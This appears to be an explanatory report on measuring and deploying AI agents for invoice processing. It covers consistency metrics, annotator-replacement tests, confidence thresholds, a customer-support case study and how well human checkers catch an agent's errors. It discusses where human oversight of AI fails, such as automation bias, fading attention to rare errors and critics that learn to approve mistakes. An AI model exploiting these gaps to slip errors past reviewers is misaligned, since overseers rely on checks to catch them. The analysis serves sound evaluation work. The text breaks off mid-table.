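Two agents with the same 4% error rate can have different pass^5 scores, where pass^5 is the chance of processing the same invoice correctly in all five attempts. An agent that always fails on the same 4% of invoices and gets the rest right scores 96%. An agent that has a 4% chance of failing on each attempt at any invoice scores 0.96^5, or about 82%.

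In an ordinary month, both agents make about 400 errors, because the office decides each invoice only once. The difference between them matters if the office runs every invoice twice and sends disagreements to a clerk. The inconsistent agent would give different answers on about 768 invoices and be wrong both times on only 16. The consistent agent, like the identical copy described earlier, would repeat all 400 errors, so none of them would reach the clerk.

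Repeated attempts also don't replace new cases. Running 1,000 invoices ten times produces 10,000 results, but for the consistent agent, the office learns nothing more about its error rate from the last 9,000.

### The alternative annotator test

These calculations all require correct answers to compare against, which nobody can establish for some work, such as judging the tone of a letter. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs only several people's answers to the same cases. The test is designed for researchers who want a language model to replace annotators, the people who label data. It requires at least three people and usually 50 to 100 cases.

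Suppose clerks A, B and C and the agent decide the same 100 invoices. All four agree on 81. On another 9, the agent agrees with two clerks and the third differs, and each clerk is the one who differs three times. On the last 10, the three clerks agree and the agent differs.

The test first leaves out clerk A. For each invoice, it compares how well the agent and A match the two remaining clerks. The agent matches them better on the 3 invoices where only A disagreed, and A matches them better on the 10 where only the agent disagreed. They tie on the other 87. Ties count for both, so the agent does at least as well as A on 90% of invoices, and A does at least as well as the agent on 97%.

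The method then subtracts a cost allowance from the person's score, because people are more expensive than the agent. Calderon and colleagues suggest subtracting 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled workers and 10 for crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. The clerks count as skilled workers, so their 97% becomes 82%. A statistical test checks whether the agent's 90% is above 82% by more than luck would explain. If the agent were no better than the lowered score, the chance of a result at least this strong would be about 1.3%.

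The test repeats this for B and C, with the same result, and corrects for making three comparisons. After this correction, the agent beats all three people if each of these chances is below about 2.7%. Its winning rate, the share of people it beats, is therefore 100%, above the 50% it needs to pass.

Yet every clerk matched the others more often than the agent did. If the majority is right, the agent is wrong on 10% of the invoices and each clerk on only 3%. The agent passed because of the 15-point allowance. Even a program that approves everything could have produced these figures, if all three clerks rejected the 10 invoices where the agent disagreed with them, and only one clerk rejected each of the other 9 disputed invoices. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always gives the most common answer can pass when one answer dominates. To prevent this, they give more weight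 to cases with rare answers. Each of the 10 rejections would then count roughly nine times as much as an approval, and the program would fail.

In the paper's own experiments, on nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of instructions. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so the more lasting result is how much the allowance matters. In a comparison of four models, almost none passed with an allowance below 5 points, and almost all passed with one above 30.

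### AltRA-Test and the 100 cases

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to decide every case, which is awkward in an office where shifts change. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) lets different people decide each case, though each case still needs answers from at least three.

The method repeatedly draws a random set of cases, allowing repeats, and forms a panel of three human answers for each. It then makes a second version of each panel by replacing one randomly chosen human answer with the model's. It calculates agreement, corrected for chance, for both versions. The model passes if the mixed panels' agreement is reliably no more than a small margin below the human panels' agreement. The default margin is 10% of the disagreement among people. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panels' agreement must reliably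 stay above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default instructions, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35.3%. When each model could use its best of up to five kinds of instructions, the pass rate was 47.3%, which is the basis for the paper's claim that models pass in about half of set-ups. The lower figure is a better guide for an office that will choose its instructions before the test, because trying several and keeping the best gives a model extra chances to pass. Results varied greatly by task, from rating restaurant reviews, where every model passed, to judging how persuasive a text was, where none did.

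Models that passed with 300 cases typically needed only about 111. That is far fewer than the 10,000 invoices needed for a one-point margin, because these tests tolerate much larger differences. Suppose an agent and a clerk are equally good, but on 12% of invoices one of them matches the remaining clerks better than the other does. At the 5% significance level that Calderon and colleagues use, a test with a 15-point allowance needs about 46 invoices for 90% power, while a one-point allowance would require about 10,300.

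The simulations behind AltRA-Test also involved large differences, with the better and worse models' error rates differing from those of the simulated people by about six percentage points or more. With 100 cases, 88% of the better models passed and fewer than 5% of the worse ones did. On tasks with only two possible answers, only 82% of the better models passed even with 200 cases, so an office that approves or rejects invoices should plan for more than 100 cases.

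### Matching a panel and being correct

Both tests have the same weakness as the agreement rate, because a model can do well on them by repeating people's mistakes. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the model that would score highest on their test always gives the majority's answer, even when the majority is wrong. Omar and colleagues say that their test can't detect errors the model shares with people.

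Agreement with people is still useful evidence when they are usually right. One dataset in the AltRA-Test study consists of photographs with known correct labels, on which the average person was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least that accurate passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

When people barely agree with one another, passing the test is very weak evidence that an agent matches them. In simulations where human agreement was below 0.05, a model that answered at random passed 62% to 92% of the time. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

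The invoice office has a better option, because a senior clerk can work out the correct answers from the documents. For this situation, Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test that compares the agent and each clerk with the correct answers instead of with one another. It sets the cost allowance to zero when the aim is to show that the agent is better than people. An agent with a 4% error rate could beat only D and E of the five clerks described earlier, however many invoices the office checked. Its winning rate would be at most 40%, so it would fail, even though it makes fewer errors than the five clerks' average.

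## How is only part of the work handed over?

The invoice office's agent gets 4% of invoices wrong, but the errors are probably not spread evenly. The agent may almost never fail on a clean one-page bill from a regular supplier, yet often fail on handwritten credit notes. Selective automation therefore has the agent finish the invoices it will probably get right and leaves the rest to clerks.

To separate the two groups, the office needs a confidence score for each invoice, which estimates how likely the agent's decision is to be correct. The office also has to choose the threshold above which the agent decides alone.

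### The price of a higher threshold

Raising the threshold usually reduces errors among the finished cases, but it also reduces coverage. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), who work for the company Egen AI, measured this trade-off in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They used about 10,700 questions, nearly all of which came with a passage containing the answer. A small language model got 81% of them right. They trained a program to predict which answers were right, then looked for the threshold that would reach each accuracy target. The approximate results, scaled to 10,000 questions, are below.

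| Accuracy required of finished answers | Finished without a person | Wrong among those | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 10,000 | 1,900 | 0 |
| 90% | 8,550 | 855 | 1,450 |
| 95% | 6,210 | 310 | 3,790 |
| 97% | 3,820 | 115 | 6,180 |

Stopping the first errors takes few checks. Moving from no threshold to the 90% target stops 1,045 wrong answers from going out unchecked and requires 1,450 checks, or 1.4 per wrong answer. Moving from 90% to 95% takes about 4 checks per wrong answer, and moving from 95% to 97% takes about 12. If a wrong answer costs $100, even the last step is worthwhile when a check costs $5, but not when it costs $10. This assumes that the person checking always catches the error, which is generous.

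The amount of coverage lost for each gain in accuracy can also vary between types of work. *RadAnnotate* (2026) describes a test of software that labels the contents of radiology reports. For one type of label, a higher threshold raised the share of correct labels from 92.7% to 97.8% but cut coverage from 98.8% to 64.6%, a loss of about 7 points of coverage for each point gained. For another type, the loss was less than 4 points for each point gained. The invoice office could likewise set one threshold for ordinary bills and another for credit notes.

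### Where the confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the agent how sure it is. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, this did not work. The model gave only eight different scores across all the questions, and no threshold based on them reached even 90% accuracy.

The best program instead read the model's internal state, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. An office that rents a model usually can't see these. Programs that read only the text going in and out work with any model, but the best of them finished 22.7% of answers at the 95% target, compared with 62.1% for the program that read the internal state. The model tested had only 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and larger models may judge their own answers better.

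A score is calibrated if it matches the probability that a decision is correct, so that 90% of the decisions scored 0.9 are correct. Calibration isn't enough for selective automation. Suppose the invoice agent, which is right 96% of the time, gave every invoice a score of 0.96. Its scores would be calibrated, but any threshold would let through either all the invoices or none.

The office needs correct decisions to score higher than wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch's best program did this well, with an AUC of 0.88, but its scores were badly calibrated, off by 0.22 on average and mostly too low. A simple rescaling reduced the average error to 0.006. Because the rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, it can't fix scores that rank them badly.

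The score also has to cover the whole decision. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes scoring the chance that every critical fact in a document is correct. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of five facts on an invoice right, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 95% chance of getting all five right.

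### Testing the threshold

The office chooses a threshold by trying several on a sample of adjudicated invoices. The one that looks best may do so partly by luck. Alves and Vermeersch chose a threshold for one of their text-only programs that should have given 97% accuracy. On answers they hadn't used to choose the threshold, accuracy was 94.2%, so the error rate was nearly twice the intended 3%.

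*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends choosing the threshold on one sample, testing it on another, and never relaxing it after seeing the test errors. If no threshold meets the limits, the agent shouldn't finish any documents alone.

Even a statistical guarantee can fail. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies AI judges that decide whether an agent completed its task. One certificate allowed 98% of the verdicts to take effect without human review, and was supposed to have at most a 5% chance of exceeding the error limit. When the researchers tested it by resampling the tasks, it exceeded the limit 17.5% of the time. A likely reason is that attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the verdicts provided less evidence than their number suggested.

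A threshold can also stop working when the cases change. On six new sets of questions, Alves and Vermeersch's small model got only 65% right. At a threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of the finished answers fell from 95% to 88%. Even when they used the new answers to choose a new threshold, they could finish only 20.7% of the questions at 95% accuracy, about a third of the original share. If the invoice office starts receiving a new kind of invoice, it should send all of them to clerks until it has tested the threshold on a sample.

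### How T-Tech trained its agent and critic

T-Tech's customer support system is one of the few examples of selective automation with published results from live office work. Borovkov and colleagues describe its two models, a policy and a critic. The policy proposes the next action, such as opening a procedure, filling in a field or writing to the customer, and the critic estimates whether that action is right.

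T-Tech trained the policy on the recordings from its logging stage. It kept the policy small, at 7 billion parameters, so that it would respond quickly at a reasonable cost. On recorded sessions, the policy matched the operator's complete action 65% of the time. The best of the larger general models, Gemini 3 Pro, did so 33% of the time. These models received the same session history and written instructions, but weren't trained on T-Tech's records. Newer models would probably do better, and a mismatch isn't always a mistake, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the instructions left out much of the job.

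In the copilot stage, operators had to approve only critical actions, those that affect the customer or the company. Each correction gave T-Tech an example of a difficult case. Adding 40,000 of these to 170,000 ordinary examples raised the policy's accuracy on difficult cases from 14.9% to 25.7%, while accuracy on ordinary cases barely changed. Since the policy still disagreed with the operator on about three-quarters of the difficult cases, T-Tech needed a way to recognise when it was likely to fail.

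T-Tech trained the critic on operators' decisions to accept or reject proposals. Given the session so far and the proposed action, the critic outputs "accept" or "reject". The probability it assigns to "accept" is the confidence score. In a test on past decisions, the critic's precision was 74.7%, compared with 70.8% when the team used the policy's own confidence as the score.

The team then sets a threshold so that operators would accept a target share, such as 90%, of the critical actions that pass it. It chooses a starting value using copilot data held out of training, then adjusts it during the calibration period, while a person still reviews the final step. If operators often refuse to close sessions or have to repair earlier steps, this suggests that the threshold is too low. In the automation stage, an operator takes over when an action scores below the threshold, and the agent later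 continues from where the operator left the session.

T-Tech trains a separate policy and critic for each group of customer issues. Rare issues stay in copilot mode, because a critic trained on only a few examples may be unreliable.

### What the critic learns from rejections

Operators accepted most of the agent's proposed transfers but only about half of its proposed messages. They also accepted 86.7% of its proposed clicks and 84.8% of its proposals to close a chat.

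Borovkov and colleagues sorted the rejected proposals by cause, based on a review of 100 examples from each of seven groups.

| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent made a mistake | 43.2% |
| The action was acceptable, but the operator preferred another | 37.2% |
| The agent lacked information or couldn't take the necessary action | 6.9% |
| Other | 12.7% |

The third group includes customers who sent photographs, which the agent couldn't see, and cases that needed a phone call. The agent's mistakes included opening the wrong procedure and closing a chat before the work was finished. Some of these mistakes may have been easy to prevent. Borovkov and colleagues estimate that up to 26% of all rejections may have resulted from how the system assembled and shortened the session history, which sometimes removed an important message.

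Because the critic learns from what operators accept, a target of 90% acceptance doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy. The critic can learn to block good messages because operators like to add a friendlier greeting, which reduces coverage. More dangerously, it can learn to approve mistakes that operators usually miss. The invoice office could avoid some of this by asking clerks to record why they reject a proposal and training the critic on adjudicated decisions where these exist.

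### What happened when T-Tech removed the final confirmation

Borovkov and colleagues randomly assigned customers to groups in three live tests. They measured the average time an operator spent per customer, counting fully automated sessions as zero.

| Comparison | Customers per group | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, then selective automation | 15,500 | 227 seconds | 139 seconds | 39% |
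| An older scripted chatbot, then selective automation | 77,000 | 125 seconds | 105 seconds | 16% |
| A person confirms the final step, then no confirmation required | 17,000 | 187.66 seconds | 150.13 seconds | 20% |

Borovkov and colleagues report the last reduction as 25%, but their figures give 20%, because they divided the 37.53 seconds saved by the new time instead of the old one. All three reductions were statistically significant. The comparison with the chatbot shows the smallest saving and is probably the best guide for an office that already automates simple cases with fixed rules.

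The agent completed 45% of sessions alone, but operator time fell by only 39%, probably because the sessions left for people took longer than average. Assuming one session per customer, operators spent about 253 seconds on each session they still handled, up from 227. A manager who cut staff by 45% because the agent handled 45% of sessions would have cut too many.

The 45% figure may also overstate how many problems the agent solved. A session counted as automated if the agent was waiting for a reply and the customer never answered, and some of those customers may have given up. If a customer wrote again after the time limit, that counted as a new session.

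To check quality, trained evaluators scored chats from 0 to 100 without knowing how each had been handled. Three evaluators independently scored each chat, and 400 chats a day were scored from each part of the traffic sampled. None of the three tests showed a statistically significant change in correctness. That alone doesn't show that quality stayed the same, and Borovkov and colleagues give neither the average scores nor a non-inferiority margin. But the samples were probably large enough to detect a substantial decline. If the evaluators scored 400 chats a day from each group for a week, and scores varied as much as the team assumed, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

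The paper is less clear about which actions the agent could take alone. According to the system description, the agent may carry out critical actions, including sending messages, once the critic approves them. According to the ethics statement, messages to customers require explicit human approval. These statements conflict for the 45% of sessions that had no operator, unless the agent resolved those sessions without writing to the customer. Before setting any threshold, an office copying this design should list the actions that always need a person.

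### READY and the amount of checking

T-Tech adjusted its threshold while the system was running, but *READY or Not* describes a way to choose one beforehand. An office using the READY method first decides how reliable the combined work of the agent and its reviewers must be. It then finds the cheapest arrangement that meets this target on one set of cases, freezes it, and tests it on another set. If the office changes anything after seeing the results, it must test again on new cases.

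When the agent finishes its work before anyone decides whether to check it, the reliability of the combined process is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is coverage, a is the share of unchecked results that are correct, and h is the share of cases sent to reviewers that end up correct. An agent can therefore improve the result in two ways, by making fewer mistakes or by giving its mistakes lower confidence scores so that they go to a person.

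READY comes mainly from researchers at Scale AI, which sells training data and testing services for AI. The paper applies its method to 16 agents and 750 cases from Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues' *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark produced largely by the same team. Each case asked a question about a patient's record, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent could answer yes or no, or report that the data were missing or medically ambiguous. It also stated its confidence, which served as the score.

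The team used 375 cases to choose each agent's threshold and the other 375 to test it. For a target of 76%, it chose the highest coverage that gave an estimated reliability of at least 81%. The extra five points allowed for luck in choosing the threshold. A threshold passed the test if the lower 95% confidence limit on its reliability was at least 76%. Across a range of targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds passed with the extra five points, compared with 46% without them.

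Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first 375 cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at the 76% target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a reviewer and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence scores separated correct answers from mistakes better, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with GPT-5.4's 0.60. Neither AUC is high, but both agents' confidence scores were of some use, unlike those of the small model in Alves and Vermeersch's test.

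The procedure gave poor results for two other agents. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to reviewers and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but the lower limit of that estimate was 72.5%, so it failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five different confidence scores, and the only threshold that met the target with the required margin sent every case to a reviewer, so it qualified without automating anything.

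The review rates also aren't the minimum needed for 76% reliability. In the test, the estimated reliability was 82.8% with GPT-5.4 and 85.6% with Sonnet 5. At a lower threshold, chosen for a less demanding target, Sonnet 5 sent 12.0% of cases to reviewers instead of 29.6%. Its estimated reliability was then 81.7%, with a lower limit of 78.3%, so it would still have passed at 76%. The team couldn't switch to that threshold after seeing the test results without breaking its own rule.

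### The reviewer nobody tested

No people reviewed the cases in *READY or Not*. The paper assumes that 90% of the cases sent to a reviewer end up correct, whatever kind of cases they are. About 27 of Sonnet 5's 85.6 points of reliability come from this assumption.

The results depend heavily on reviewers' accuracy. If reviewers get only 80% right and the team chooses the thresholds again, GPT-5.4 has to send them 68.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 41.6%. *READY or Not* also reports that the original thresholds pass only if reviewers get at least 80.5% right for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. The lower minimum for Sonnet 5 gives an office more room for error, and the office can measure its reviewers' accuracy to see whether they are comfortably above the minimum.

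The comparison also depends on what counts as success. When the team required a correct answer with no serious fault in how the agent reached it, GPT-5.4 needed review of 46.9% of its work and Sonnet 5 needed review of 41.6%, about half the previous gap. The paper calls both agents undeployable under this stricter definition, but its results show both passing.

The 76% target is low for this hypothetical office. If reviewers get 90% right on any case, sending them everything gives 90% reliability. Aiming for 76% would mean accepting up to 14 more errors per 100 cases in return for less checking. Even at an 85% target, every agent had to send more than 90% of cases to reviewers, so an office that wanted to match the assumed reviewers would have almost nothing to hand over.

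READY can still be useful because it lets an office choose its own target and replace the assumed 90% with a measurement. But that measurement has to come from the cases the agent would send to people, since these are likely to be harder than average. Reviewers can also make mistakes of their own, especially after seeing the agent's answer.

### Choosing the right cases

A confidence score shows where the agent is likely to be right, but the office also needs to know whether its clerks would do better on the same cases. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 invoices are easy and 4,000 are hard. The clerks make errors on 2% of the easy ones and 9.5% of the hard ones, for the usual total of 500, or 5%.

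The office hands the easy invoices to the agent, which gets 4% of them wrong. The clerks got only 2% of these invoices wrong, so errors on them rise from 120 to 240. The clerks still make 380 errors on the hard invoices, which brings the total to 620. The overall error rate therefore rises from 5% to 6.2%, even though the agent's error rate is lower than the clerks' 5% average.

If the agent also gets 4% of the hard invoices wrong, the office has four ways to divide the work.

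| Who decides | Errors on easy invoices | Errors on hard invoices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks decide everything | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| Agent decides easy, clerks decide hard | 240 | 380 | 620 |
| Agent decides everything | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Clerks decide easy, agent decides hard | 120 | 160 | 280 |

The obvious way to divide the work produces the most errors, and the reverse produces the fewest. Real agents will often do worse on invoices that people find hard, so the last row may not be the best in practice. But some invoices that are hard for people may be easy for an agent, such as a 30-page bill with hundreds of small amounts to add up.

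*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) proposes a general rule for this choice. For each case, the office estimates how likely people are to be wrong and subtracts how likely the algorithm is to be wrong. It then gives the algorithm the cases with the largest differences. The office can try handing over different shares of the cases and keep the share with the fewest expected errors.

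The test used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors examine for damage caused by diabetes. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5%, and the algorithm's was 4% when it decided every case. Dividing the cases between the doctors and the algorithm reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. One reason was that the algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the cases and far more than average on a small group.

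The other reason was that Raghu and colleagues used the doctors' freed time to get more opinions on the remaining cases. The invoice office could do the same. If the agent takes the easy invoices and makes 240 errors, the clerks would have to cut their errors on the hard ones from 380 to 260, or from 9.5% to 6.5%, to bring the total back to 500. Extra time or a second clerk might achieve that, but not if the office cuts staff as soon as the agent takes over the easy work.

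The change can also make the clerks look worse. Once they handle only hard invoices, their measured error rate rises from 5% to 9.5%, even though each clerk is as accurate as before. A manager who compares that rate with the agent's 4% on easy invoices may decide to automate the hard ones too, without any evidence of how the agent performs on them.

To avoid these mistakes, the office should compare the agent with the clerks only on the invoices that pass the threshold in shadow mode. Since these invoices are easy, the margin should be smaller than before. With a half-point margin, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 16,500 invoices for each side. At 6,000 easy invoices a month, collecting them would take nearly three months if the agent and the clerks decide the same ones. The office has to do this before the handover, while clerks still decide the easy invoices.

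## Do people who only check the agent improve the result?

Checking improves the result only if the checker corrects more results than they spoil. The catch rate is the share of wrong results that the checker corrects, and the spoil rate is the share of correct results that the checker makes wrong. An office needs to know both rates, whether the agent checks the clerks or the clerks check the agent.

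### When the agent checks people

In the adjudicated month described earlier, an agent that checked the clerks' work would raise 700 objections, of which 400 (57%) would be right and 300 would be false alarms. It would find 80% of the clerks' 500 errors and miss the 100 that it also made itself.

The final result depends on what the clerks do with the objections. If they accepted every objection, the office would end up with the agent's decisions and its 400 errors. If they corrected their mistake after 80% of the useful objections and wrongly changed their decision after 10% of the false alarms, 80 of the errors the agent found would remain and there would be 30 new ones. With the 100 errors nobody noticed, the total would be 210, less than half the number the clerks make alone.

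The 80% comes from *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checking in the main American food assistance programme. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, that 80% of its flags are real, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real ones. When people reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors if reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors, and 21 did if they corrected all of them. The number also rose to 21 when the AI detected errors perfectly and reviewers still corrected 80%, so better reviewers helped as much as a better AI. These results rest on assumptions, and nobody has measured the 80% in a real benefits office.

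Experts may make more errors after seeing an AI's estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. They were right to switch 29 times and wrong 38 times, which left them with nine more errors. Time pressure didn't make wrong switches more common, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate when they did switch wrongly.

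False alarms also often lead people to stop using an aid altogether, according to automation research described in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The problem gets worse as the clerks improve, because a larger share of the agent's objections are false alarms. If the clerks made only 100 errors a month and the agent's rates stayed the same, the agent would find 80 of them and raise about 313 false alarms. About four out of five objections would then be wrong, and a busy clerk would have good reason to ignore them.

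*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for using AI as an auditor because its errors are largely unrelated to people's lapses of attention. It recommends measuring how many errors people and the AI catch together, how closely their errors are related, and whether people act on the AI's warnings. These measures are sensible, but the claim that the errors are largely unrelated needs testing in each office.

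### Why a good checker may be a poor producer

A manager who sees that the agent found 400 errors in a month, but not that it also raised 300 false alarms, may conclude that it could do the clerks' work. While the agent only checks, a false alarm takes a few minutes of a clerk's time, provided the clerk keeps the correct decision. If the agent made the decisions, each false alarm would be a wrong payment or a wrong rejection.

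Checking can also take much less skill than producing. A simple program that compares each invoice number with those already paid could find most of the duplicates that clerks miss, but it couldn't decide whether to approve an ordinary invoice. An agent that checks a finished case benefits from work the clerk has done, such as finding the right order or phoning the warehouse about a missing delivery note.

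Seeing the clerk's answer can make the agent a worse checker too. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, asked agents to recalculate published results from the original data and code. Ten of the tasks lacked something essential, so the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, recognised this every time when it had only the data and code. When it also had the published paper, it recognised this 63.3% of the time, apparently because it took the expected number from the paper. The rate for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fell from 100% to 90%.

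Ten tasks with three attempts each is a small sample, but the invoice office can easily avoid the risk by having the agent decide before it sees the clerk's decision, as in shadow mode, and only then compare the two. This also gives the office evidence about the agent's own decisions, which it will need before the agent and the clerk swap roles.

### When people check the agent

Once the agent produces the work, the clerk starts from a finished answer that is usually right. Researchers divide the resulting automation bias into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't point it out. A clerk makes the first kind of error by paying the wrong amount because the agent recommended it, and the second by failing to notice a missing delivery note that the agent didn't mention.

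A wrong suggestion from an AI can make the people checking it much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside each. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

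Other studies have found much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to rush. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. That is encouraging for an office whose clerks know invoices well, but experience isn't complete protection, since the radiologists were experts too.

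The design of the check also affects how often people correct the agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If a clerk can approve an agent's answer on an invoice with one click but must fill in six fields to reject it, the office will probably get more approvals than it should. The office could let clerks flag a problem with one click and collect the details afterwards.

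A checker also needs something to check against. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the relevant information is available from whether the person can notice it. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary can't tell that the agent misread the scan, however alert the clerk is. More explanation from the agent won't necessarily help. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when they make checking easy compared with doing the task alone. Highlighting the total on the scan would make checking easier in this way. A fluent paragraph about why the invoice is valid might only make a wrong answer more convincing, a risk with language models that *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) also points out.

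Another remedy is to have clerks decide on an invoice before they see the AI's answer. This reduces over-reliance, but it saves no labour on those invoices because the clerk still does the whole job. It makes more sense to do this for a small random sample than for every invoice.

### When errors become rare

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research which found that people are more likely to miss a rare signal as it becomes rarer and as they spend longer watching for it. A clerk who checks 200 invoices a day will encounter about eight errors if the agent's error rate is 4%, and about one if it is 0.5%. As the agent improves, the clerk may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors, so a catch rate measured on an early version may overstate the rate for a later one.

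*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests that attention can fade very quickly. Its participants oversaw an agent whose work sometimes contained defects with no outward sign. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. With so few cases, the true gap could be much smaller, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. The participants' overconfidence is more worrying for an office. They were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the outcome of the previous round didn't correct this, so asking clerks whether they are checking carefully will reveal little.

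### Measuring a checker with planted errors

The approval rate doesn't measure how good the checking is, because a clerk who approves everything and a clerk who checks a perfect agent both approve 100%. To measure the catch rate, the office can mix results it knows are wrong into the agent's ordinary output and count how many the clerks correct. If they correct 50 of 100, the catch rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 40% to 60%.

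The planted errors should be copies of mistakes the agent has actually made, since crude fakes would be too easy to spot. They should also be few. Adding 100 planted errors to a month's 10,000 invoices raises the share of wrong results from 4% to about 5%, which the clerks are unlikely to notice. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, so we can't tell from it how radiologists would behave with an AI that rarely fails. The office must make sure that no planted payment goes out, and it should tell the clerks in advance that it plants errors, but not where.

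Afterwards, it can show the clerks what they missed. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI should build in and test this kind of learning. The feedback may help clerks find more errors, and another round of planted errors would show whether it has.

To measure the spoil rate, the office mixes in results that a senior clerk has already confirmed as correct and counts how many the clerks change for the worse. Because spoiling is rarer, this needs more cases. If clerks spoil 10 of 1,000 correct results, the estimate is 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Given the costs below, that range is wide enough to change the decision.

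### Professionals and the strongest models

An experiment at Yale suggests that people can do more than let errors through. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through Prolific, an online research platform. They completed tasks from their professions, such as interpreting a statistical test or evaluating supplier contracts, in about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each person either no AI or one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the $15 payment.

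The quality comparison covers the non-agentic tasks, which involved analysis and writing but no outside tools. People working alone averaged 3.52, and people with any of the models averaged 4.34. Merali also collected answers the models had written on their own and had them graded the same way.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.52 |
| Weaker models alone | About 3.3 to 3.7 |
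| People with weaker models | About 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | About 5 to 6 |
| People with the strongest models | About 4.3 |

People therefore raised the weaker models' scores by more than half a point but lowered the strongest models' scores by one or two points. Participants would often have earned the bonus by submitting a top model's answer unchanged.

However, the experiment does not show that people make a finished draft worse when they edit it. Participants worked with a chatbot, and the models' own answers came from a separate exercise with only 109 answers from 11 models. Some participants may never have asked for a complete answer, or may have asked badly. They may also have had a financial reason to rewrite good text. Merali says the lowest grades, which earned no payment, typically went to work that ignored the instructions or showed evidence of bot usage.

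The flat line at 4.3 is also less certain than it looks. Among people with AI, grades did not rise with the computing power used to train their model, but the estimate allows for a gain of up to about 0.27 points for each tenfold increase, around half the 0.51-point gain in the models' own work. Grades did rise with the model's release date, but that calculation includes the people without AI, so part of the rise comes from having any model at all.

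Merali acknowledges that the tasks were short, at 20 to 60 minutes, and that the chat interface offered few tools. The online recruits also had no colleagues, customers or reputation at stake. The finding is a strong reason not to assume that a human check improves a good agent's work, but it doesn't show how often checkers in an invoice office would spoil that work.

### Researchers and ChatGPT

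A larger collaboration appears to have reached the opposite result. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science study, look for errors in its code and data, and propose further tests. Some teams used no AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead.

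| | People only | People assisted by ChatGPT | ChatGPT leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

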